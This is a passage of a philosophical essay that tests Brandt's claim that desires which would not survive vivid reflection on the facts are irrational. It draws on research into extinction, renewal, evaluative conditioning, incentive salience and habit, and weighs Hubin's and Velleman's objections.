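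Renewal is the return of an extinguished response in different surroundings. The patient may have lost her fear in the therapist's office and still feel it at school or at work. Experimenters usually study renewal by training an animal in one place, extinguishing the response in another and testing it back in the first. The response also returns when the test is in a third place the animal has never seen. According to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022), renewal is weaker when training and extinction happen in the same place and only the test happens elsewhere. Carpenter and colleagues list virtual reality environments and even being caffeinated among the changes that can bring a fear back, so the "place" need not be a physical location.

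The usual explanation is that extinction adds a new memory without erasing the old one. In *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, Bouton compares an extinguished cue to an ambiguous word. "Bat" means one thing in a cave and another at a baseball game, and learning the second meaning doesn't make people forget the first. After extinction, the smell of coffee may mean to a smoker either that a cigarette is coming or that none is, and his surroundings help determine which meaning he responds to.

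Carpenter and colleagues say that the original memory tends to prevail over the extinction memory in an unfamiliar place, which gives no sign of danger or safety. It is as though the animal first learned a general rule and then an exception that applies only where it was learned.

Bouton thinks that counterconditioning also stores new learning beside the old, so it would not erase a desire either. But it may suppress a response more durably than extinction does. *Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans* summarizes earlier experiments on fear in people, in which arousal and the expectation of shock returned less a day after counterconditioning than a day after ordinary extinction. Reinstatement was also weaker.

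### Appetites and cravings

Most of these findings concern fear, but Brandt's theory has to cover attractions too. Brom, Laan and colleagues (2014), in *Extinction and Renewal of Conditioned Sexual Responses*, looked for renewal in 40 men and 62 women. Each participant saw two drawings of cartoon-like heads. During training, each drawing appeared ten times, and one was always paired with two seconds of genital vibration. During extinction, each appeared ten more times without vibration. In the test that followed, each appeared three more times.

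The setting was either pink or yellow lamplight. For 49 participants the color stayed the same throughout, and for the other 53 it changed for extinction and changed back for the test. During extinction and the test, participants used seven-point scales to rate how each drawing made them feel, how arousing it was and how strongly they had expected a vibration. Sensors measured their genital response.

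When the original lighting returned, both men and women again expected vibration after seeing the drawing previously paired with it. Women also found that drawing more pleasant and arousing again. Participants whose lighting had never changed did not show this recovery. The lighting had a moderate effect on expectation (0.08 by partial eta squared, a common measure of effect size) and on women's arousal (0.11), and a large effect on women's feelings about the drawing (0.19).

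Genital responses did not return in either sex, but the experiment could hardly have shown a return, because the men had never acquired such a response to the drawing and the women's had not fully extinguished. The men's liking for the drawing could not return either, because they had not come to like it. Men's expectation of vibration also rose after the other drawing, which had never been paired with vibration, so part of what returned may have been a general anticipation produced by the light. The women's liking for a cartoon head after ten pairings is very different from a wish for fame, but it is an attraction to something originally neutral, and it returned when the lighting changed.

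Cravings show a similar pattern. Brom and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Van Gucht and others, in which an experimentally induced craving for chocolate returned after extinction in a different setting. Participants' craving for chocolate also diverged from their expectation of eating it, which suggests that desire does not simply follow prediction. Brom and colleagues give the example of someone who develops a craving for internet sex at home and loses it in a clinic. The craving may be as strong as ever when he next uses his own computer.

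Brandt inferred from successful therapies that confronting facts can remove desires. But for drug cravings, the best therapy is uncertain. Hogarth (2014), who tested three ways of extinguishing drug-seeking triggered by cues in smokers and drinkers, described the best method as still unclear.

### Two explanations of the return

Paskewitz and colleagues argue that the Rescorla–Wagner rule implies pure unlearning only if the learner ignores its surroundings, but Rescorla and Wagner's original paper treated the surroundings as another cue. The learner predicts the outcome by adding the strengths of all the cues present, and the error in that prediction changes the strength of each one.

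Suppose the smell of coffee starts with a strength of 1 and the room where extinction takes place starts at 0. If both have a learning rate of 0.3, the first trial lowers each by 0.30, and the strengths then change as follows.

| Trials without the outcome | Smell | Room | Prediction in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0.16 |
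| 3 | 0.53 | −0.47 | 0.06 |
| Many | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

The response has disappeared in the room because the room has become what psychologists call a safety signal. Its negative strength cancels the smell's remaining strength. In a neutral place the smell still has a strength of 0.50, so half the response returns. The learner has unlearned half of the association, and the room was masking the rest. The proportions depend on how noticeable the room is. If the learner hardly noticed it, the room would mask less of the association and the learner would unlearn more.

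The same arithmetic explains reinstatement. If the outcome occurs in the room without the smell, the room's strength rises, so it cancels less of the smell's strength. To explain spontaneous recovery, Paskewitz and colleagues also assume that negative strengths decay over time and so cancel less of the smell's strength. Simple addition fails to predict the results of one kind of experiment. Animals go through extinction with two cues, each in a different room, and the experimenter then swaps the rooms. Both rooms should be safety signals, so the swap should make no difference, but the animals respond more to the swapped cues than to cues in their usual rooms. The setting must therefore also affect what a particular cue means.

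Gershman and colleagues propose instead that the learner sorts its experiences by their hidden causes. While shocks follow a tone, an animal attributes both to one cause. When the shocks stop, the animal is surprised enough to infer that another cause has taken over, and it forms a new association under that cause, leaving the old one intact. Its response to the tone then depends on how probable it considers each cause.

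In the model, events close together in time tend to share a cause, and the weight of each past event is 1 divided by the time since it happened. If an animal has one training session, one extinction session a day later, and a test the day after that, training has a weight of 1/2 and extinction has a weight of 1. Leaving other evidence aside, the animal gives the old cause a probability of one third. If the test instead comes thirty days after extinction, the weights are 1/31 and 1/30, and the probability of the old cause rises to almost one half. The old response recovers because extinction no longer seems much more recent than training.

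This model also explains how a learner might revise the original memory. If the animal hears the tone once shortly before extinction begins, it may infer that the old cause is active again and apply what it then learns to the old association. Gershman and colleagues cite experiments in rats and humans in which a reminder ten minutes to an hour before extinction reduced later responding. Results have varied, but Carpenter and colleagues report a meta-analysis of human studies that found a small-to-moderate benefit (effect size 0.40). Brandt required people to represent the facts "at an appropriate time", and this research suggests that such a time might be ten minutes to an hour after a reminder. Anna, for example, might do best to picture her parents' faces, wait ten minutes and then think about what plumbers actually do.

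### Whether a desire that returns has survived

Suppose Anna reflects in her study all winter, and by spring the thought of becoming a plumber no longer bothers her there. Then she visits her parents, sees her cousin's van in the drive and recoils. Her aversion has survived in the drive but not in the study, and Brandt's definitions do not specify which place counts. His remark that a desire is irrational only to the extent that reflection would diminish it does not help much, because if her aversion behaved like the smell in the table, it would have diminished completely in one place and by half in the other.

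Brandt could point to his 1970 definition, which asks whether a desire would survive while a person is vividly aware of the facts. Anna was not thinking about the facts when she saw the van, so her reaction would not count. This reading is fair, but it makes failing the test less significant. A desire that disappears only while someone holds certain facts in mind may still exist, just as a film can distract a person from a toothache without treating it.

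A better reply is that the test can require reflection in many settings. Since the procedure is hypothetical, Brandt can make it as long as he likes and have Anna go over the facts in the study, in the drive, at her parents' table, before and after coffee, and again a year later. Carpenter and colleagues report that varying the settings and stimuli during extinction reduces renewal, both in the laboratory and in exposure therapy for specific phobias. Renewal is weaker when extinction takes place where training did, which suggests that Anna should do some of her reflecting in the house where she learned the dislike. If the dislike then faded everywhere, it would be irrational in a much stronger sense than if it faded only in her study.

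It is hard to know what the settings are. Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, tested seven pigeons in a large cross-shaped arena. Each arm had its own colored lighting and a big landmark on a screen, and the birds pecked at small touchscreens near the floor. They first learned which of two symbols earned food. Training then continued in another arm, where the touchscreen had a different background color and neither symbol earned anything, until the birds stopped choosing the symbol that had earned food.

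In the final test, the researchers restored either the original arm or the original touchscreen color, but not both. The small patch of color produced the strongest renewal when it had been on the screen while the birds made their choices. Timing was crucial. In a second experiment, the researchers showed the color only at the start of each trial to weaken its connection with the choice. They conclude that animals learn what counts as the setting, and that almost any stimulus can become part of it.

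If people are similar, the difference that matters for Anna could be a tone of voice or the smell of pipe sealant rather than the room, and nobody could list the relevant settings in advance. Brom and colleagues similarly point out that therapists cannot cover every situation in treatment, so some risk of relapse always remains. For Brandt, this means that some desires may never give a uniform result, however long the reflection lasts, because they would fade in most settings but persist in a few.

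Brandt could count only the settings in which the person might act on the desire. Whether Anna's aversion is rational would then depend partly on where she lives. It might be irrational if she moved abroad and rational if she stayed near her parents. He already accepts that the verdict varies with the person and the date, so he could probably accept this too. But some settings also reinforce the aversion. If her parents still pull a face whenever someone mentions the cousin, every dinner with them repeats the original pairing, and if her dislike persists there, she may be relearning it each time. Brandt would have good reason to exclude those dinners from the test, since they expose her to other people's disapproval, but they may also be where she decides whether to take the apprenticeship.

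## Liking, wanting and habit respond to different information

Several processes can lead a person to the same object. He may enjoy it, feel drawn to it when something reminds him of it, or follow a routine that ends with it. Experimenters have separated these processes, more cleanly in animals than in people, and a fact that changes one may leave the others unchanged. Brandt asks whether a desire would survive the facts, which treats the desire as one thing that either lasts or fades.

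### Acquired likings

In evaluative conditioning, people come to like or dislike something because it occurred together with something they already liked or disliked. Advertisers rely on this when they show a perfume beside a famous actress. Extinction, which here would mean encountering the perfume repeatedly without the actress, works well on expectations. But buyers don't expect the actress to appear when they open the bottle, so it isn't obvious what they should learn from her absence, and extinction may have nothing to correct in their liking for the perfume.

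Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1989), in *Once in Contact Always in Contact*, tested this on 32 students. Each student rated photographs of faces from −100 to 100. The researchers picked out the three faces the student liked most, the three the student disliked most, and some the student felt roughly neutral about. Nine neutral faces then appeared ten times each, always followed a few seconds later by the same liked, disliked or neutral face. Afterwards the students rated the faces that had come before liked ones 30.5 points higher than those that had come before disliked ones.

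The researchers next showed the nine faces alone, five times each for some students and ten times for others, which is usually enough to weaken a conditioned response considerably. The gap was still 29.1 points. When 31 of the students came back two months later, it was 28.9 points. About 8 points of the gap existed before the pairings, because the researchers sometimes had to use slightly liked faces in the liked pairs and slightly disliked ones in the disliked pairs, but the rest appeared afterwards and hardly faded.

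The students were largely unaware of this effect. When they returned, they said their opinion of about three quarters of the faces from liked pairs had not changed, but their ratings of those same faces had risen by 13 points on average. None of the students who noticed a change in their opinion of a face attributed it to the pairings. This makes it harder to examine a taste by reflecting on its origin, since people may not realize that something caused it.

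In 2002, Dirk Hermans and other psychologists ran an experiment that paired faces with an unpleasant electrical stimulus. They asked participants what they expected, which Baeyens and colleagues had not done with their students. When the stimulus stopped coming, participants stopped expecting it but still disliked the faces.

In *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning*, Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues (2020) ran seven preregistered studies with 1,071 participants. People pressed one key when they saw a pleasant food and another when they saw an unpleasant one, and each press brought up an invented brand name. They came to prefer the brand that followed the pleasant food, by about 1.25 standard deviations. The researchers then tried to undo this preference, for example by having the key presses bring up nothing or by showing the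 brand names alone. Overall, these procedures changed the preference by only 0.02 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.23 to 0.28).

Hughes and colleagues advise caution about that figure because they designed the procedures mainly to undo a different preference, and one procedure gave people more practice with the foods and brands. The other preference was for Chinese characters that participants could connect with the foods only through the brand names. But this preference did not weaken either (0.06, interval −0.11 to 0.22).

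Reversing the experience had much more effect. In a study of 95 people, some went through a further stage where the brand that had followed pleasant food now followed unpleasant food, and vice versa. Their rated preference was 1.07 standard deviations weaker than that of people who skipped this stage. Liking seems to respond more to a new unpleasant association than to the end of a pleasant one.

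If so, Brandt has part of an answer to the objection about Christmas carols. Reminding oneself that carols are different from presents only separates the two, and the love of carols would probably survive that. But the same reasoning counts against his treatment of Anna, who was supposed to lose her dislike of plumbing by separating it from her father's expression. She might do better to picture something good about the work itself, such as a family's relief when she fixes their heating.

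Frederik Aust, Julia Haaf and Christoph Stahl argued in 2019 that liking outlasts expectation because people answer questions about the two differently, so the difference need not mean that people learn them by different processes. To say whether a shock is coming, people go by what has happened lately. To say how much they like a face, they sum up everything they remember about it, so ten old pairings with a shock still count after the face has appeared ten times without one. In three experiments, liking and expectation stopped diverging when the researchers got participants to judge how they felt about a picture at that moment. When the researchers also got them to base their expectations on the whole history, expectation became more persistent than liking.

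Likings can weaken. Hughes and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which evaluative conditioning was smaller after extinction than before it, though still substantial. If Aust and his colleagues are right, Anna might truthfully say that she dislikes plumbing because she is summing up twenty years, yet feel nothing unpleasant when she thinks of it that same afternoon. Brandt wants to know whether the aversion is still there, so her feeling at the time seems better evidence than her summary.

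### Wanting without relearning

Enjoying something is different from feeling drawn to it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge (2018) writes that he and his colleagues thought the two were the same until the late 1980s. They judged rats' enjoyment by their facial expressions, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, no longer made any effort to eat, but they licked their lips as usual at a sweet taste. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine system with an electrode, rats ate intensely but showed no extra enjoyment.

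Berridge calls this pull incentive salience. It makes a reward, or a cue that predicts one, attractive and hard to ignore. He contrasts it with cognitive desire, in which a person has an aim in mind and may be able to say what it is. People usually feel both for the same thing, but drugs can produce one without the other. Some people with Parkinson's disease take medicines that act directly on dopamine receptors, and 15 percent or more of them begin to gamble, shop or pursue sex compulsively, apparently without enjoying it more than before. The compulsions typically decline when the patients reduce or stop the medicine, and both changes happen without the patients learning anything new about gambling.

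In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) produced an even sharper change in rats. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

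After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a lack of sodium. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not rise, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Over 80 percent of them also made the face that rats make at pleasant tastes. Several days later, once their sodium had recovered, the rats partly returned to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

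All of the rats' experience still linked the lever to something disgusting. Their bodies had changed, and one could describe this change as information about themselves. But the lever attracted them before they had a chance to discover that salt tastes good to an animal in that condition.

Ordinary learning models do not allow such a sudden reversal. Temporal-difference learning, which extends the Rescorla–Wagner rule to rewards that lie further ahead, gives each situation a value V:

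V(now) = r + γV(next)

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of the situation that follows because it is more distant. The learner adjusts V a little whenever things turn out better or worse than V predicted. The salt lever had a negative V, and on this model it could become attractive only after the rat had tasted salt with pleasure, probably several times. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, therefore let the state of the body alter the reward term at the moment when the animal meets the cue:

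wanting(now) = r̃(r, κ) + γV(next)

κ (kappa) is a positive number that stands for the current state, and r̃ is the reward as that state modifies it. When the state is the same as it was during learning, κ is 1 and the equation reduces to the ordinary one. For changes in strength, r̃ is κ × r, so hunger might double the pull of a cue for food and a large meal might reduce it almost to nothing. For reversals, r̃ is r + log κ. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues give a cue for strong salt a learned value of −1.3. With κ at 5, multiplying would make this −6.5, and the rat would avoid the lever even more. Adding log 5, or about 1.6, makes it 0.3, which is mildly attractive.

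Zhang and colleagues object to changing the sign of r, as *Neural networks with motivation* (2019) does in its most basic example, because this would reverse the animal's ranking. Suppose a rat values three salt solutions at −0.3, −0.8 and −1.3. Changing the signs makes the most disgusting one the best, while adding 1.6 to each leaves them in the same order. *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (2018) argues that multiplication is enough if an object has several attributes with separate multipliers. A lack of sodium could then make the sodium in a solution more attractive without changing how harsh the solution tastes.

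In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the body's state changes how much an animal wants something without changing what it has learned. This would explain why the rats went back to avoiding the salt lever without tasting the salt again.

Salt may be unusual, though. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the dopamine neurons of normal rats became less active than usual when the rats tasted salt. In rats short of sodium, the same neurons responded more strongly to salt than they had to sugar. Its authors know of no other food that can be a punishment or a reward depending on the body's state. So the experiment gives no reason to think that a wish for fame could reverse quickly.

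A state that strengthens an existing attraction is much more common. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that learned to expect sugar after two cues in a row. Both amphetamine and a history of large doses of it made certain neurons respond more strongly, mainly to the second cue, which was also when the rats searched most eagerly for the sugar. The drug had less effect on the neurons' response to the first cue, which gave the earliest warning of sugar, or to the sugar itself, which presumably gave the most pleasure. Berridge believes heavy drug use can leave the human dopamine system overreactive in a similar way for years. On his account, cravings triggered by cues can even grow during the first weeks of abstinence, while the drug itself may give less pleasure than it used to.

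### Habits and the devaluation test

A habit can keep an animal working for something it neither likes nor wants. Psychologists test for habits using outcome devaluation, which makes an outcome worthless to an animal after it has learned to earn it. In the procedure that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used in the early 1980s, hungry rats learn to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, with no lever present, the experimenter lets them eat pellets and injects them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, and repeats this until they refuse the pellets. Control rats receive the same injections at other times, so they are ill as often but still like pellets. Finally, all the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

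The final test must withhold the pellets. If pressing still delivered them, a rat could press, taste one and stop, which would show only that it had learned from the bad taste. Without them, a rat will press less than the control rats only if it combines two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. Adams reported in 1982 that rats did press less after 100 rewarded presses. After 500, rats that would no longer eat the pellets still pressed about as much as the control rats.

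Psychologists call behavior goal-directed if it declines after its outcome is devalued and habitual if it continues. The usual explanation of the difference comes from reinforcement learning. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, distinguish a model-based method, which uses a representation of the world to predict what will follow and how good it will be, from a model-free method, which gradually builds up stored estimates of value from past experience.

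Suppose a pellet was worth 1 to the rat during training and is worth −1 after the illness. A model-based learner predicts that pressing the lever will produce a pellet, which is now worth −1, so it doesn't press. A model-free learner has only a stored value for pressing, which is close to 1. That value doesn't record that the reward was a pellet, so the illness cannot change it. The value will fall during the test because pressing produces no pellets, but it falls just as slowly in the control rats.

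*Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, by O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, reviews evidence that at least partly distinct brain systems carry out the two kinds of learning. People seem to use both at once. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave participants a choice between two options. Each option usually led to its own pair of further options, which sometimes paid money, but occasionally led to the other option's pair. Suppose a participant's choice leads to the other option's pair and the participant wins money. A model-free learner will repeat the first choice because a reward followed it, while a model-based learner will switch because the other option leads more often to the pair that just paid. The participants' choices showed a mixture of these patterns.

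Brandt's procedure might still change habits, although a fact about an outcome cannot directly change a stored value that does not represent the outcome. In Dyna, a design the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, an agent imagines acting, uses its model to work out what would happen, and updates its stored values as if that had really happened. If people do something similar, repeated and vivid imagining would gradually change a habit when a single statement of the fact could not. This is probably the best argument for Brandt's insistence on repetition, which would work even if the person had believed the fact all along.

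Information alone may not change even goal-directed action. In 1992 Bernard Balleine reported an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food while hungry and were then tested when full. They pressed as much as hungry rats unless they had previously eaten that food on a full stomach. Apparently they had to eat the food when full to learn that it was worth less to them in that state. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts findings of this kind with the salt experiment, in which rats responded to a new state at once. Perhaps the pull of a cue adjusts to the body's state immediately, while the value of an action's result changes only with experience. If so, a man who reads that wealth will not make him happy could be like Balleine's rats, and might learn it only after a dull year of being rich.

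### Attempts to produce habits in people

Researchers have found it hard to produce habits in people by training alone, but Elizabeth Tricomi and two colleagues reported a success in 2009. Participants pressed buttons to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. In the final test, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

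In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which they failed to find any such effect of long training, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. Eva Pool and colleagues then ran a preregistered study in four laboratories and again found no overall effect. Their exploratory analysis suggested that long training made calmer participants more habitual, while participants who felt more stressed were already habitual after moderate training. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs confirming.

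People may form habits that they can usually override. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues had participants practice for days which key to press for each of several symbols, then changed the correct key for some of the symbols. Participants pressed the new keys when they had time to think, but often pressed the old ones when they had to answer within a fraction of a second. An outcome devaluation test without time pressure could miss a habit like this.

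Laboratory training is also very short. Someone who has smoked twenty cigarettes a day for twenty years has lit about 146,000 of them, often in the same few places. Yet smokers' choices can still depend on what tobacco is worth to them at the time, not purely on habit. Lee Hogarth and Henry Chase reported in 2011 that smokers who could earn either tobacco or chocolate chose tobacco less once it had been devalued, even though the test delivered neither.

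### A smoker who knows the facts

Martin has smoked for twenty years and knows the medical facts about smoking. He used to think that cigarettes calmed him down. Then he read that they mostly relieve the tension caused by going without them, and he stopped expecting them to do more than that. The part of his desire that rested on his old belief was instrumental, and it ended when he saw his mistake, as Hume said it would.

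A man likes the smell of tobacco, which filled his grandfather's workshop. He knows that his grandfather died years ago and that the smell no longer has anything to do with him, but he still likes it. Given the evidence on evaluative conditioning, reviewing these facts would probably do little to change that. Picturing a hospital ward whenever he smelled tobacco might make him like it less, but the cause could then be the new association rather than the facts.

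On a quiet morning, Martin can look at a cigarette packet with indifference. After an argument at work, he finds the same packet hard to ignore, though he knows as much about lung cancer as he did before. Brandt's procedure does not specify whether he should be calm or upset when he reflects, or which mood counts when someone checks whether the desire has survived. As with Anna's surroundings, Brandt could require the desire to fade in every mood, and the model of Zhang and colleagues suggests how Martin might meet that condition. If reflection reduced the learned value of smoking to zero, that value would stay zero however much stress multiplied it. If reflection only masked the value, as extinction often does, enough stress could still bring the craving back.

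Martin also has a habit of reaching into his coat pocket when he leaves the office. He did it again this week, a month after throwing away his last packet, without thinking about cigarettes. If he imagines smoking at that moment and sets its consequences aside, he may find that the idea doesn't attract him at all. Brandt could reasonably say that this habit is not a desire, so his test does not apply to it. But Brandt would then have to be more careful about inferring desires from behavior. A man who still lights cigarettes after months of reflection may have an intrinsic desire to smoke, or he may have lost the desire and kept the routine. To tell which, someone would have to interrupt him while he is holding a cigarette and see whether he minds putting it down.

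## Whether surviving the facts makes a desire rational

Suppose Martin doesn't mind at all when a friend takes a cigarette out of his hand, whether at home, at work or after an argument, so his desire to smoke has gone. Months of vivid reflection on the facts removed it, without any praise, payment or relaxation. Brandt would conclude that the desire was irrational, but psychology alone can't establish that. Reflecting on the facts may have revealed something wrong with the desire, or it may only have removed the desire, as a drug might.

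### Would survive and should survive

Wanting something for its own sake seems to give a person at least some reason to pursue it. Hubin calls a desire "rationally impotent" if it gives no such reason, and asks whether failing Brandt's test would make a desire impotent. He thinks it would not, because what matters is whether a desire *should* survive the facts, and the test shows only whether it *would*.

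The investor who wants shares in Megamotors would lose that desire if she learned that the stock is about to crash, and a friend who knew this would tell her not to buy. This seems at first to support Brandt, but Hubin argues that the reason not to buy is that she wants to make money and these shares will lose it, not that her desire wouldn't survive the news. Buying them would be just as bad an idea if some quirk of her brain kept her wanting them after she heard the news.

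Hubin notes that the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), would call this a judgment about whether buying is advisable, not about whether it is rational. Brandt himself draws a similar distinction between objectively and subjectively rational actions. Someone who would lose a desire on learning more isn't necessarily reasoning badly now.

Hubin's other cases lack the further desire that explained the verdict on Megamotors. In one, a man wants tripe for dinner but would lose the desire if he repeatedly and vividly pictured where tripe comes from. This shows only that he is squeamish. Eating the tripe would not frustrate anything else he wants, so Hubin sees no reason for him to change his plans.

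In another case, a woman wants to spend her life with someone, but her desire would not survive learning every thought that person has ever had. Unlike the tripe eater, who could look up the facts before dinner, she will never have this knowledge. Hubin asks why the effect it would have on her should give her any reason to leave. Her desire fails the test because she is insecure, and the test relies on information that will play no part in the life she is choosing.

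Both cases depend on details. If the partner's thoughts include a settled contempt for her, many people would say that she has a reason to leave, whether or not she finds out. Hubin could reply that she wants to be loved, and that this desire supplies the reason, as the wish for money did for the investor. The tripe case assumes that the man's disgust would last. Hubin says he has no reason to expect the facts to remove the squeamishness instead of the desire, but habituation is one, since pictures of a slaughterhouse may stop spoiling people's appetites after they have seen enough of them. Still, Brandt's test applies to each person separately, so Hubin needs only one person whose disgust would not fade.

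Hubin makes the same argument about desires that the test would create. The woman who would want to skydive if she knew how much she would enjoy it already has a reason to go, because she already wants pleasure. She would still have that reason even if an oddity of her brain meant that no amount of reflection could make her want to skydive. And if picturing the origin of tripe would give the man a positive desire to avoid it, he still has no reason to avoid it tonight, when he has no such desire. So the fact that reflection would make someone want to do something seems neither necessary nor sufficient for their having a reason to do it.

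Brandt can answer that he wants to reform the ordinary use of "rational", not match it. This answers the complaint that nobody would call the tripe eater irrational, but it leaves Hubin's question open, because a new sense of "rational" is useful only if people have some reason to care about being rational in that sense.

Brandt devotes a chapter to that problem and offers two reasons. The first is that people prefer their desires to be rational, because they are uncomfortable with desires they know the facts would remove. The second is that irrational desires tend to harm the people who have them. He concedes that the argument fails for anyone "uninterested in happiness or avoiding dissonance". Hubin accepts both reasons for most people but points out that they appeal to desires people already have. The reasons also apply to some irrational desires more than others. Anna's dislike of plumbing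 could keep her from a satisfying career, while the desire for tripe does the man no harm, and he may feel no discomfort about it.

### Restricting how a fact may act

Another response is to count only some of the ways a fact can change a desire. Brandt's rule was that a fact is relevant to a desire if awareness of it would affect that desire. He saw that distasteful facts might weaken unrelated desires, so he added two conditions. The fact must not have the same effect on every desire, and its effect must depend on its content.

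These conditions seem to exclude Hubin's strangest case, in which being aware of all the relevant facts puts the brain in an electrochemical state that produces bizarre desires or destroys the capacity to desire anything. Losing that capacity affects every desire alike, and the electrochemical effect presumably doesn't depend on what the facts are about.

But Hubin gives an example that meets both conditions. Vivid awareness of Nazi atrocities might take away his desire for dinner without weakening all his desires, and it might strengthen his desire to oppose fascism. The effect also depends on the content, since other information would not have affected his appetite. Brandt's rule therefore makes the atrocities relevant to whether he should want dinner.

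A defender of Brandt could propose a stricter test, in which a fact must weaken a desire by undoing whatever created it. Anna's dislike depends on an association between plumbing and low standing, and the facts would separate the two. The facts about the slaughterhouse only add something unpleasant, without undoing whatever created the liking for tripe. In learning theory terms, the test would allow extinction and discrimination but exclude counterconditioning. It would also exclude habituation, so a man's desire for fame would not fail the test merely because he had grown bored with imagining it.

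This condition gives better answers, but the test would then rule out few likings. In the experiments on invented brands, counterconditioning changed people's preferences far more than extinction did. If acquired tastes generally work like this, most would survive a test that allowed only extinction and would count as rational by default.

The condition also excludes what seems to be a model case of facing the facts. A smoker who pictures himself breathless on the stairs gives cigarettes an unpleasant association, as the diner does to his meal when he pictures the slaughterhouse. Breathlessness seems to count against smoking in a way that the slaughterhouse doesn't count against dinner, but the two thoughts work on the mind in the same way. One possible explanation is that the smoker wants to breathe easily, in which case another of his desires explains the difference, as Hubin says. Another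 is that breathlessness is bad and a harmless dinner is not. Brandt can't give this second explanation, because he wants to use the test to explain what "bad" means.

Accurate information can also strengthen a desire. Suppose Martin, who no longer wants to smoke, pictures the warmth of the first cigarette of the morning and the ten quiet minutes on the back step. These thoughts are accurate, and they might bring the desire back. Brandt's 1979 definition counts a desire as rational if the procedure would produce it, so whether Martin's desire is rational depends on whether these thoughts would outweigh the thought of lung disease once he had pictured both as vividly as possible. The pleasures have an advantage because he has enjoyed them thousands of times and has never had lung disease.

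### What "ideally vivid" means

Brandt requires people to represent the facts "in an ideally vivid way", which assumes that there is only one such way, or at least that all such ways would have the same effect. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, argues instead that people can represent the same facts in different ways, and that these representations can affect their desires differently. If so, Brandt's requirement does not determine a single set of desires.

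Suppose a surgeon tells one patient that nine in ten people survive an operation and another that one in ten die from it. The patients have received the same fact, but the first may want the operation and the second may not. Martin could learn about his risk of lung cancer from a percentage, from a drawing of a hundred smokers with some shaded in, or from a film of one man's last week in a hospital. The film is the most vivid, but it shows someone who became ill, and an equally vivid film could show a man enjoying a cigarette on his ninetieth birthday.

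Martin could watch both films, but someone would have to decide how many of each kind he should see. Even if the numbers matched the statistics, someone would still have to decide what each film should show, such as whether the camera follows the patient's face or his wife's. More detailed images wouldn't settle this, because either version can be made more detailed.

The word "vivid" may cover more than one quality. *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness* discusses why imagining the events of a novel usually produces more emotion than imagining those of a philosophical thought experiment. A natural explanation is that the novel is imagined more vividly, but existing accounts of vividness don't make clear why it would be. A person may be able to imagine something in great detail without feeling much, or feel a great deal about something imagined only sketchily. Brandt needs to say whether he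 means detail or emotional force. If he means detail, some people could complete the procedure without being moved by anything they pictured. If he means emotional force, he has to say how much emotion a fact deserves, and that looks like a judgment of value.

The order of the facts raises a similar problem. Hubin observes that a desire's survival would matter much less if it depended on that order or some other arbitrary feature of the process. Simple learning rules make such dependence quite likely. Suppose facts work like conditioning trials, and V stands for how attractive Anna finds plumbing. Each attractive fact moves V 30 percent of the way toward 1, and each unattractive fact moves it 30 percent of the way toward 0. V starts at 0.5. If Anna hears about the pay first and the cramped crawl spaces afterward, V rises to 0.65 and then falls to about 0.46. If she hears about them in the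 other order, V falls to 0.35 and then rises to about 0.55.

Repetition doesn't remove the difference. If she keeps alternating between the two facts, V settles into a cycle, at about 0.41 after she thinks of the crawl spaces and 0.59 after she thinks of the pay. In general the gap is a/(2 − a), where a is the fraction of the distance that V moves each time. If a is 0.05, the gap is less than 0.03. But vivid thoughts are supposed to be powerful because they have a larger a, so on this model the result depends more on which fact came last when the facts are more vivid.

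Brandt could require a desire to survive every accurate representation of the facts, in every order. This would extend the procedure just as adding more settings did for Anna, but the definition would then need three verdicts, because some desires would survive every version of the procedure, some would survive none, and many would survive only some. A definition can leave some cases undecided, as "bald" does, without being seriously flawed. It would be a fault if most of the desires that people actually wonder about were left undecided, and nobody has the evidence to say whether they would be.

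### Whether a reaction fits the facts

A belief can respond to evidence and still be unreasonable. Suppose a juror hears that the defendant owns a red car and becomes convinced of his guilt. The evidence changed her mind, but it doesn't support her conclusion. We can criticize her because there are standards for how much evidence supports a belief, and they don't depend on how strongly the evidence affects her.

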